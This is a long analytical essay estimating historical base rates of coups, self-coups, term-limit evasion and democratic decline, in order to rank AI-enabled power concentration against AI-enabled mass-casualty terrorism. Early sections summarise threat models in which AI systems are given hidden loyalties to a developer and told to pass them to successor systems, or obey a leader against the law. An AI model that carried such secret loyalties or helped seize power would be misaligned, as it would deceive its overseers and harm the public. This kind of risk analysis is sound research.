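# Base rates of power-seeking rulers and mass-casualty terrorists

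## Why would past motives matter for ranking AI risks?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous because it pursues goals that nobody intended, or because people misuse it. A small group could use AI to take control of a state, and a terrorist could use it to kill on a vast scale. Some researchers think the seizure of power is the larger of these two dangers, partly because many people in the past have tried to seize power, or to keep more of it than the law allows, while very few have tried to kill as many people as possible.

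That argument depends on base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined group over a defined period, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for the future. No ruler has yet commanded an army without human soldiers, and no lone attacker has yet used AI to build a plague, so neither event has a past frequency to look up. But there is historical evidence of how often people in a position to seize power tried to, and how often anyone set out to cause mass death. The argument uses this evidence to estimate how common such motives are, and assumes that AI will provide the means to act on them.

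### Why obedient AI leaves both dangers in place

Obedient AI reliably does what its controller intends, whatever that is. Much technical work on AI safety, called alignment, aims at something close to this. An obedient system would not turn on its makers, but it would also obey a controller who wanted to abolish elections or release a virus. *Alignment is not all you need* considers a world in which engineers have solved malfunctions and alignment, ordinary misuse is under control, and every government deploys only obedient systems. In that world, whoever controls those systems would still control most of the world's productive capacity.

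In this ranking, concentration of power means one person or a small group gaining control over one or more states without effective checks. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a more extreme outcome in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, and capturing one government is a possible step towards that. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin uses "misuse" to cover wars and totalitarian takeovers as well as terrorism. The historical argument requires a narrower meaning, in which terrorists or lone individuals use AI to cause mass deaths.

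Would-be rulers have always needed other people. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson (also of Forethought) explains how a minority of an army can carry one out. Because soldiers want to end up on the winning side, the plotters take a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army falls into line. Keeping power is harder. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that faced such wide discontent that it handed government back to a more democratic regime. A usurper with machines that could fight, administer and do the country's work would not need anybody's consent.

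In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that would-be mass murderers have usually lacked the ability. A person able to make and release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but doesn't know how to grow a pathogen. An AI that walked him through the process over weeks or months, fixing each mistake as it came up, would give him the biologist's ability without changing his motive.

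### The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published on 15 April 2025, describes in detail how rulers and would-be rulers could use AI. They think an attempt is most likely to come from the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They use "coup" more broadly than usual, since company heads command no troops. The AI they consider would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they describe it as far beyond the systems of 2025.

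They name three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Somebody, most probably a chief executive, could build hidden loyalties into AI systems and order each generation of systems to pass them on to the next.
- A few people could have exclusive access to capabilities in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match.

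They describe several ways AI could help someone seize power. An army's machines might obey the head of state even when that breaks the law. The machines might also secretly obey their developer, or an intruder might hack them. With enough of a lead, a company or an official might build a private force before anybody noticed. AI would probably also help with older methods, such as when a sitting leader gradually removes checks on their power.

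The risk of an AI-enabled coup remains even if alignment succeeds, because engineers who can align AI to a chosen goal can align it to one person's wishes. Forethought adds that people are less likely to attempt a coup with visibly unreliable AI, because it might turn on them. Making AI more obedient therefore increases this particular risk.

The report makes modest use of history, and most of its case concerns what the technology would make possible. The authors note that there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and that coups have since become less common. They also suggest that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, which matters for interpreting the historical record.

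### Five factors

Either risk can be written as a product:

risk = N × W × T × S × H

N is the number of people with the capability, W the share of them who want to use it, T the share of those who try, S the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm if it does. Multiplying the first four gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by H gives the expected harm.

| Factor | Seizing power | Mass killing |
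|---|---|---|
| N, people with the capability | Heads of state, senior officers, leaders of AI projects | Potentially anyone who can rent a strong enough model |
| W, share who want to use it | Looks high, going by the record of coups | Looks tiny, going by the record of terrorism |
| T, share of those who try | Rises when success looks likely | Falls if the work takes months of patience |
| S, chance of success | Depends on what rivals have | Depends on defences such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders |
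| H, harm from a success | Anything from a new set of bad rulers to permanent tyranny | Anything from a few deaths to millions or more |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand people in each group have the capability, and that one in ten of the powerful would like to use it, compared with one in a million of the others. That gives 100 people who want to seize power and 0.001 who want to commit mass murder. If T, S and H are the same for both groups, they cancel, and the risk from power-seekers is 100,000 times larger, which is the ratio between the two values of W. Motive decides the ranking here because the assumptions make every other factor equal.

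### The argument in premises

No single work seems to state the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction, with parts from several authors:

1. People in positions of power often try to seize more of it when they have the chance.
2. The wish to kill as many people as possible is very rare.
3. Obedient AI would bring the capability to both groups.
4. The other factors do not differ enough between the groups to outweigh the difference in motive.
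5. So concentration of power is a larger risk than misuse.

The first premise comes from Davidson, who told 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common in history "when people can get away with it". The count of coups in the Forethought report supports this claim.

Amodei is the nearest source for the second premise, but he supports it only in part. He calls the motive for mass killing rare among people with the skill to act on it, such as scientists. He suspects that a large number of people without the skill may be willing, and he expects that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it.

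Forethought supports the third premise for rulers, and Amodei supports it for loners. Amodei also quotes the technologist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that new technologies would let individuals cause extreme destruction.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which nobody in particular supplies. Amodei shares the conclusion, saying he worries about the use of AI to seize power "likely substantially more so" than about its use for destruction, but he does not reach it by counting past attempts. In a footnote, he explains why he fears large actors seizing power and small actors causing destruction. An actor seizing power has to overcome everybody else, so the strongest actors are the most worrying. Weak actors can cause destruction wherever it is much harder to defend against than to cause, so the danger there comes from how many actors there are.

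### Where the argument could fail

A list of coups records attempts, so it mixes the wish for power with the chance to take it. If Forethought is right about opportunists, much of what looks like a high W is really a high T in countries with weak governments. Hadshar grants in her 80,000 Hours profile that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups. The United States, which Forethought treats as the country at the frontier of AI, is a mature democracy, so the rate in fragile states may be a poor guide to its risk. A list of coups would also miss some ways of gaining power. Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks an elite with strong enough AI could come to dominate a country without any coup or dramatic end to its democracy, while elections continued but no longer mattered.

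The record of mass killing has the opposite defect, because it can miss people who wanted to kill but never had the means. Amodei uses this to explain the awkward fact that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack takes high ability, only able people will succeed, however many others wanted to do the same. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average mass shooter in the United States is a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. How much AI would help someone like him matters a good deal.

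Amodei says the best objection to his own worry is that a biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men, and may demand more patience than most of them have. If so, many people could have the capability and not use it. He thinks this is flimsy protection, and notes that murderers' methods go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooting became more common afterwards, with no new technology to explain the change. Such shifts make it hard to treat a past rate as fixed, since it could rise or fall.

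The ranking of the two risks also depends on how many people hold the capability. In the worked example, both groups had a thousand members. If a billion people instead had access to an AI that could help them kill on a vast scale, and the shares stayed the same, the one in a million who wanted to do so would number 1,000, against 100 would-be usurpers. The order of the two risks would reverse even though nobody's motives had changed. Amodei's point that the motive "only has to materialize once" can be written as a formula. If each of N people independently has a chance p of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a billion and N at a billion, that is about 63%.

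More holders do not add to the danger of a power grab in the same way, since they get in one another's way. Forethought says that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. For terrorism, 80,000 Hours says the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Assuming that usurpers and mass murderers have equal capability therefore overlooks how widely AI spreads, since wide access favours mass murderers while concentration favours usurpers. Some companies block requests for help with biological weapons, which keeps the public from getting that help if the blocks hold, but Forethought fears that a chief executive or a head of state could demand a version without restrictions or monitoring.

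Most of the coups that make premise 1 look strong are unlike those people fear from AI. Davidson told AXRP that past coups often replaced governments that already ruled poorly, and so did less damage than a coup in the United States would, though he thinks many were still extremely bad. The feared case is closer to Hadshar's example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, except that AI might let such rulers stay in power permanently. Multiplying the frequency of ordinary coups by the harm of permanent tyranny therefore combines two different events. Martin counts the rarer event and reaches the opposite result from premise 1, rating AI-enabled totalitarianism as having low plausibility, partly because "totalitarian states are rare". He says his ratings rest on initial intuition, so they mainly show how much the result depends on which events are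 counted.

People disagree even about how harmful a successful takeover would be. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes the common view that rule by a few people with obedient AI would probably end terribly. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that secure power is a very good circumstance.

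Past mass killings by terrorists also differ from the attacks Amodei worries about. The recorded attacks are few, and small compared with a pandemic. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei worries about attacks that kill millions or more, and at the extreme about organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

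## How often have people tried to overthrow a government by coup?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. That is about one attempt for every twenty country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Forethought's figure of over 200 successful coups covers the same period. Attempts cluster heavily in some decades and countries, and the rate for a country like the United States is far below the average.

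### What the lists count

Powell and Thyne count any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to unseat the chief executive. This includes a prime minister who tries to oust his president, but not rebels or protesters. Attempts with foreign help can also count. The 1953 coup in Iran is on the list despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians removed Mosaddegh. The fall of Idi Amin in 1979 is not, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him. Attempts count even if nobody dies, and most are bloodless.

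An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. The one-week cutoff is admittedly somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to judge whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but coup leaders seldom admit what they want. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, its leaders held elections and banned soldiers from running, so even a successful coup need not be an attempt to keep power.

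To build the list, Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier ones and then checked 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records. They confirmed 450 and added seven that the earlier lists lacked. Their reasons for rejecting the rest explain much of the disagreement between lists:

- In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened.
- In 167 nobody had openly moved to take power. Most of these were plots and rumours.
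- Another 153 were attacks by rebels or insurgents.
- In 52 the person seizing power was already the chief executive.
- The remainder included popular protests, legal removals, assassinations by outsiders, and events too poorly dated to identify.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, run from the University of Illinois, is much broader. It also includes moves by rebels and sitting leaders, as well as conspiracies that never reached the stage of an attempt. The current version covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted ones and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, so anyone quoting a rate has to specify whether it includes them.

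The Cline Center's total has also grown for reasons that have little to do with new coups. The center says the version that ran to the end of 2023 had exactly 1,000 events. Of the 161 events in the two large updates since then, 66 were events that Powell and Thyne had rejected, 47 came from a rival dataset, and only 48 came from the center's regular annual reviews. Conspiracies make up 76 of the 161.

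*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced that rival dataset, Colpus, because no global list recorded who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. Colpus starts in 1946, and about half of the attempts in it failed, similar to the other two datasets. Researchers distinguish coups that end a regime from "reshuffling" coups, in which one officer replaces another at the top of a dictatorship that carries on. A reshuffling coup transfers power that is already concentrated and may not concentrate it any further. It counts fully as evidence that people want power, but very little as evidence of how often free countries lose their freedom.

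### The rate and its fall

The world had about 75 independent states in 1950 and over 190 in 2010. Adding them up year by year gives roughly 9,000 country-years, and the rates below use approximate denominators like this one.

| Period | Attempts | Country-years | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2010 | 457 | 9,000 | 5.1 |
| of which 1950–2000 | about 422 | 7,100 | 5.9 |
| of which 2001–2010 | about 35 | 1,900 | 1.8 |
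| 2011 to mid-2026 | at least 33 | 3,000 | at least 1.1 |

The split at 2000 uses Powell and Thyne's remark that the last decade of their period had almost three dozen attempts. The bottom row uses the total of more than 490 since 1950 from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). This total is an uncertain lower bound because the list changes over time. The edition of 30 September 2015, archived as *Powell-Thyne coup data*, already listed 474 events, and Powell announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

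Even so, the fall is too large for revisions to explain. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. Plotters overthrew twelve governments in 1963 and twelve more in 1966, about one in ten each year, since there were only 115 to 130 states. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, so the post-Cold War decline did not begin immediately.

Coup attempts became rarer, but their success rate did not fall. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded. Perhaps only plotters with good prospects still try, but this may also be luck. If each attempt had a one-half chance of success, 12 or more of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

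### The coups since 2020

Coups then became more frequent again, mostly in West Africa and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The main cases up to November 2026 are these:

| Country | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | |
| Myanmar | February 2021 | |
| Guinea | September 2021 | |
| Sudan | October 2021 | September 2021 |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022, September 2022 | September 2023 |
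| Niger | July 2023 | March 2021, August 2026 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | February 2022 |
| Benin | | December 2025 |

That makes 11 successes in just under seven years, or about 1.6 a year, compared with 1.5 a year from 2003 to 2010. The rise is small by the standards of the 1960s, but it looks steep because the years just before it had so few coups. The clearest successes between 2016 and 2019 were in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in 2019. Five countries account for 12 of the 17 events.

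One coup can plausibly lead to another. The juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger removed elected governments for failing to defeat insurgents but have done no better, according to expert opinion gathered in Eurasia Review's *Africa*. Niger's junta had to fight off a coup attempt on 29 August 2026. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop in which a junta centralises power without improving security, junior officers and frontline soldiers bear the losses, and their anger turns against the generals. A year before the attempt, soldiers at a garrison in Termit had mutinied over poor conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

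Guinea-Bissau's army took power on 26 November 2025, three days after an election that both the president and his main opponent claimed to have won. The new rulers promised a one-year transition. On the anniversary of the coup, they moved the elections to November 2028, as allAfrica's *Guinea Bissau* (2026) reports.

Foreign governments may also have less influence than they used to. American law bars direct aid to a government that took power in a military coup, but the Council on Foreign Relations thinks such pressure achieves less now that juntas can turn to China or Russia.

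### Poor countries, old democracies and China

Coup attempts occurred in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. Powell and Thyne count 169 in Africa, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East, 59 in Asia and 12 in Europe. Adjusting roughly for the number of states in each region gives about 7 attempts per 100 country-years in Africa, 8 in the Americas and 0.5 in Europe. Attempts were also unevenly spread within regions. Bolivia had 23 coups between 1950 and 1984, about two every three years, and Argentina had 20 over a similar period. Together they account for 30% of the total for the Americas.

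In *Poverty, the coup trap, and the seizure of executive power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups are much more likely in poor countries and that one coup makes the next more likely. If coups also keep countries poor, poverty and coups reinforce each other. Eurasia Review cites research on sub-Saharan Africa in which annual growth falls from nearly 4% before a coup to barely 1% afterwards, although economic trouble may also make coups more likely.

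Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. If dictatorships make up a little over half of all country-years, their rate of coup attempts is two to three times that of democracies. Most democracies that have coups are poor or young. Spain's 1981 attempt, for example, came only a few years after Franco's dictatorship ended.

Coup attempts are so rare in rich, long-established democracies that their rate is hard to estimate. Suppose twenty such countries had gone from 1950 to 2025, or 1,520 country-years, without an attempt. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% range at three divided by the number of observations, which here is 0.2% a year, or about 2% a decade for each country. The real record includes at least one attempt, since French generals in Algiers rose against de Gaulle in 1961. The evidence therefore rules out a rate as high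 as Bolivia's for such countries, but it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a hundred per decade from one in ten thousand.

The United States, which builds most frontier AI, has had either zero or one coup attempt since 1950, depending on the definition. The Cline Center classes the assault on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup, in which a sitting leader takes powers the constitution denies. The assault would not count under the definition used for Powell and Thyne's list, the best known, which deliberately excludes self-coups, because the attackers wanted to keep the sitting president in office.

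China's two best-known possible coup attempts also fall outside that definition. According to the Chinese government, Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, plotted to kill Mao in 1971 and died in a plane crash as he fled. Historians still argue over how far Lin was involved. Powell and Thyne don't count a plot that a government alleges afterwards if there was no visible move to take power. In October 1976 Hua Guofeng, who had succeeded Mao, arrested the radical leaders known as the Gang of Four, but he was removing rivals, not a head of government. China kept Lin's death from its public for months. The coup lists rely mostly on Western newspapers, which could easily miss a failed plot in such a closed system, so a short Chinese record is weaker evidence that coup attempts were rare than a short American one.

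### Who attempts coups, and why other soldiers join them

Senior officers lead more coups than any other group, though soldiers of middle and low rank lead a substantial share. Civilians sometimes start coups too. Powell and Thyne include them because members of the government often act first without the army, which later decides whether the attempt will succeed. A list of only military coups would therefore include the attempts that the army joined and miss many of the failures. In Senegal in 1962, for example, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the army.

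Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why coups depend so much on the rest of the army. Like Davidson, he says that soldiers want to be on the winning side, and he adds that they also want to avoid a civil war within the army. So each soldier tries to guess what the others will do, knowing that they are guessing about him too. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

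A simple model shows how it works. Let p be the chance, in a soldier's own estimate, that the coup succeeds. If he backs the plotters he gains a when they win and loses b when they fail. If he backs the government he gains c when it survives and loses d when it falls. He does better with the plotters when

p × a − (1 − p) × b > (1 − p) × c − p × d

which rearranges to

p > (b + c) / (a + b + c + d).

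If all four stakes are equal, the threshold is one half. Suppose instead that a failed plotter faces execution while a defeated loyalist only loses his post, say b = 10, d = 2 and a = c = 1. The threshold rises to 11/14, or 79%, so even a soldier who dislikes the government will defend it until he thinks the coup is very likely to succeed. A loyal soldier will abandon the government once he is sure that everyone else has. Either outcome can sustain itself, because soldiers back the side they expect to win, and their support makes it win.

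Singh calls announcing a victory before it has been won "making a fact". The radio station matters so much because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and every listener knows that the others are hearing it too. This also helps explain why most coups are bloodless, since nobody is left to fight once everyone expects the same side to win.

Plotters' rank determines how they can shape those expectations. Generals can use the chain of command to call a meeting of commanders and present the takeover as settled. Mid-ranking officers command units but have no authority over their peers, so they seize a few symbolic places and go on air. Sergeants and junior officers have to take over their own units before they can persuade anybody else. Singh finds that coups from the top succeed most often and coups from the bottom least often. Some of that difference may come from selection, because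 a general with good information can wait for a favourable moment, or give up the idea without anyone hearing of it.

Two recent cases in Niger fit the pattern. In 2023 the commander of the Presidential Guard overthrew the president he was supposed to protect, and is still in power. The young soldiers who rose against him in 2026 took the airport and an air base and tried to breach the palace perimeter, according to Premium Times' *Niger* (2026). They lost after several hours of fighting. Russian forces also intervened, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

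Roughly half of all coup attempts have succeeded, and if Singh is right, the plotters needed thousands of strangers to believe in them. Obedient machines would remove that need, so the historical success rate probably understates how often AI-enabled coups would succeed. The historical rate of attempts may also be too low for predicting AI-enabled coups, since many people must have given up on a coup because they could not count on the army. The coup lists don't show how many, because they don't record motives.

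### Plots that nobody carried out, and plots that nobody made

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because newspapers often miss them and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, and nobody knows whether they would have acted. The Center for Systemic Peace keeps its own list, which records plotted and alleged coups separately.

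Claims of this kind are still hard to check. Premium Times reports that Niger's government blamed the August 2026 mutiny on a network led by France, and that France called the charge "pure fiction". Judgements also change. The Cline Center first listed events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later downgraded them to a conspiracy.

Leaving out real plots that the police stopped early makes the rate too low, while including invented plots would make it too high. Adding all 167 cases that Powell and Thyne rejected because there was no open move to take power would raise the world rate from 5.1 to 6.9 per 100 country-years, a modest change compared with the sixteenfold gap between the Americas and Europe. Gaps in press coverage seem to matter less. Powell and Thyne checked whether the coups they could not verify were concentrated in particular regions or years, and found no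 statistically significant pattern.

The 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders are omitted for a different reason. They were real, and many succeeded, but they were not attempts to overthrow the leader in office.

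## How often do leaders already in office try to escape the limits on their power?

Powell and Thyne found the 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders only because earlier lists had labelled them coups. Researchers who searched specifically for such events have found nearly three times as many.

Goldsmith (2024) counts a power grab as a self-coup if it is sudden and illegal and the sitting national leader takes a direct part. He combined eight existing datasets with his own research and confirmed 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet his criteria. John Chin, Joseph Wright and David Carter, who built the Colpus list of coups, estimate in their *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022) that there were 148 attempts between 1946 and 2020, 110 of them in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The totals are similar, but the two lists may not contain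 the same events, because Goldsmith found that earlier datasets disagreed about where and when self-coups had happened.

Using the same rough count of states as before, there were about 11,300 country-years from 1950 to 2022. That gives 1.3 self-coups per 100 country-years, or 2.1 if the doubtful cases are included. There were a little over 4 ordinary coup attempts per 100 country-years in the same period, or about three for every self-coup.

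These rates are per country, and each country has one leader at a time but may have dozens of officers and ministers in a position to start a coup. If there were 30 of them, and one person led each coup, the rate would be about 0.14 per 100 person-years, roughly a ninth of the rate for leaders. The 30 is invented, but with any realistic figure, the leader is much more likely to try than any one of the people below. Ambition may explain some of the difference, since people rarely become president without seeking the job. Opportunity must explain some of it too, because a president already commands the army and the police and only needs them to keep obeying.

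It is hard to say how often self-coups succeed. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, but that test doesn't work for self-coups because the leader already held power. A leader may also fail to close parliament and still stay in office.

Many leaders escape the limits on their power so gradually that the escape has no exact date. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, argue for treating sudden and gradual cases together. Researchers have studied "executive aggrandizement" in democracies and "personalization" in autocracies, but leaders in both do much the same things, such as closing parliaments and avoiding term limits. A gradual takeover can also begin in a democracy and end in an autocracy. Baturo and Tolstrup give the example of Hugo Chávez, who won a free election in Venezuela in 1998 and abolished term limits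 by referendum in 2009. Counting gradual cases covers more of the relevant behaviour, but researchers must then decide when a decade of small steps amounts to an attempt.

### Presidents who reach a term limit

Term limits make it easier to tell whether a leader has tried to escape the limits on their power, because the constitution sets a date by which the leader has to go. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the countries that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000, apart from a few very small or unusual ones. It found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out between 2000 and August 2018. In 60 of these cases somebody tried to get round the limit, and 40 of those attempts succeeded.

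The success rate of 67% is higher than the rate of about one half for ordinary coups. The share who tried is less clear. Sixty out of 234 is 26%, but Versteeg and colleagues say that at least a third of incumbents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. Their third presumably uses a smaller denominator, of about 180. In six of the 60 cases, a past or future president stood to gain. Óscar Arias, for example, asked Costa Rica's supreme court to lift the limit so that he could run again after leaving office. Without those six cases, the share falls to 23%.

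The share of term-limited presidents who try to stay in office is probably the cleanest measure of motive in any of these records because, unlike the coup lists, it also counts those who left without trying. All the presidents faced the same temptation at a date known in advance, and they knew from holding the job what they would be giving up.

Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step, such as a bill or a court case, as an attempt to escape the limits. For anything less formal, they looked for concrete action by the president and some public unrest over the proposal. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia counts because he harassed his opponents to get an amendment and withdrew his support only the day before the bill was due in parliament. They left out Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never backed the idea of a third term, though talk of it brought huge crowds into the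 streets. They also left out President Trump's remarks about staying on, which they took to be jokes.

The presidents faced the same temptation to stay in office, but their chances of succeeding differed widely. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay, and said he did nothing because he knew an attempt would fail. He is counted among the 174 presidents who did not try. Others in that group must have made the same calculation without admitting it, so the 26% who tried is a lower bound on the share who wanted to stay.

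Not every leader who tries to stay in office is a would-be tyrant. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia amended the constitution to win a second term, tried for a third, lost in court and left. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions for Paul Kagame to run again, and the official result of the referendum on allowing it was 98.9% in favour. That figure is unreliable, but Kagame really was popular, and a popular president can easily persuade himself that the country needs him. The 26% figure measures how often presidents try to keep power for longer than the rules allow. Presumably fewer want to rule without any checks at all.

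The sample also leaves out some of the most entrenched rulers. Kings and prime ministers usually have no term limit to evade. Presidents who evaded their limits before 2000 are missing, and so is Xi Jinping, whose second term was still running when the survey ended.

### How presidents stay on, and what stops them

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
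| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. An earlier study found nine who did between 1870 and 1993, so leaders seem to have become more careful. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the clarity of term limits. People can argue for years about whether a government has violated free speech, but it is obvious when a president exceeds a two-term limit. China's government often disregards the free-speech clause in its constitution without changing it, but when Xi wanted to stay in office, his party amended the term limit, with 2,958 of the 2,964 legislators voting in favour.

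When a term limit is clear, a president who stays past the published date gives soldiers and citizens the same signal on the same day, somewhat as the radio broadcast does in Singh's account of coups. An amendment removes that signal if it passes, but the campaign to pass it is highly visible. Most of the amendments that failed did so because of popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliament buildings.

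Courts did much less to stop these attempts. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop one, when it blocked Uribe's third term. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, judges helped the president stay in office.

### Countries in decline

As Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán had no term limit to evade, but his government weakened the courts, the press and the fairness of elections over many years. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg tracks such changes by asking thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions and combining their answers into indices from 0 to 1.

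*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that democracy was declining in 44 countries at the end of 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021. About 41% of the world's people live in those 44. Under V-Dem's method, a country enters an episode of decline when its score for electoral democracy starts to fall by more than 0.01 a year and the falls add up to more than 0.1.

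Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%) have since become autocracies. This figure only approximates the share of declines that end in autocracy, because the list includes only declines still under way. Countries leave the list when they recover or when the decline ends in a stable autocracy, as in Russia and Türkiye. Eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so some of them may still become autocracies.

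The countries now recovering allow a rough check. Nine were democracies when they began to decline. Five of these began recovering while still democracies, and four became autocracies first, though three of those four have since been democracies again. Adding these nine to the 28 gives 19 breakdowns in 37 declines, or 51%. Roughly half is therefore a reasonable estimate, though breakdown can be temporary.

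Breakdown also includes outcomes well short of dictatorship. V-Dem classes a country as an electoral autocracy when it still holds multiparty elections but they are no longer free and fair enough, or when critics and opposition groups have too little freedom. Hungary has been in that class since 2018 and Mexico since 2024. This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' claim that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship.

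Not all of the 44 declines were caused by an ambitious leader. Military coups caused the declines in Burkina Faso and Niger, and those coups are already in the coup lists. Libya's decline came with a civil war. In Peru, which has had seven presidents since 2021, some scholars blame the legislature for the decline.

Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Its democracy score has fallen by 0.218 since 2023 and is back at its 1965 level. Among countries whose decline did not follow a recent period of democratisation, only Hungary, Serbia and India have fallen further, and each took more than a decade. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger drop in a single year than the United States, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after a self-coup.

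They attribute the fall to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency under Donald Trump. Their measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Their measures of elections have hardly changed. They still classify the United States as an electoral democracy, but it is close enough to the boundary that it might belong in the higher class.

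These scores are expert judgements about a very recent year, and V-Dem revises its past scores every year. If they are roughly right, the United States is less well protected than its long history without coups suggests.

### Is the decline real?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade. Instead of expert ratings, they used indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections.

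Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and objective indicators. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about democratic decline, and may now mark governments down for conduct they would once have overlooked. Or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng accept that the second explanation is possible but do not think the existing evidence establishes it.

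Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that objective indicators also involve judgement, since somebody has to choose them, and that Little and Meng's cover only part of democracy. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how countries are averaged. When every country counts equally, V-Dem's index of liberal democracy has fallen by only 10% since its peak in 2012. Nord and colleagues' claim that democracy is back to its 1978 level is about the average citizen, so populous countries such as India and the United States weigh heavily in it. The modest fall in the average country is fairly close to what Little and Meng found.

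The term-limit survey gives some support to the idea that leaders have become subtler. If presidents who want to stay now always find a legal route, a count of open violations will miss them all. The survey also avoids bias from pessimistic experts, because whether a president left by the due date is a matter of record. It is therefore a better basis for estimating motive than the V-Dem episodes, though it covers fewer kinds of behaviour.

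### Martial law in South Korea

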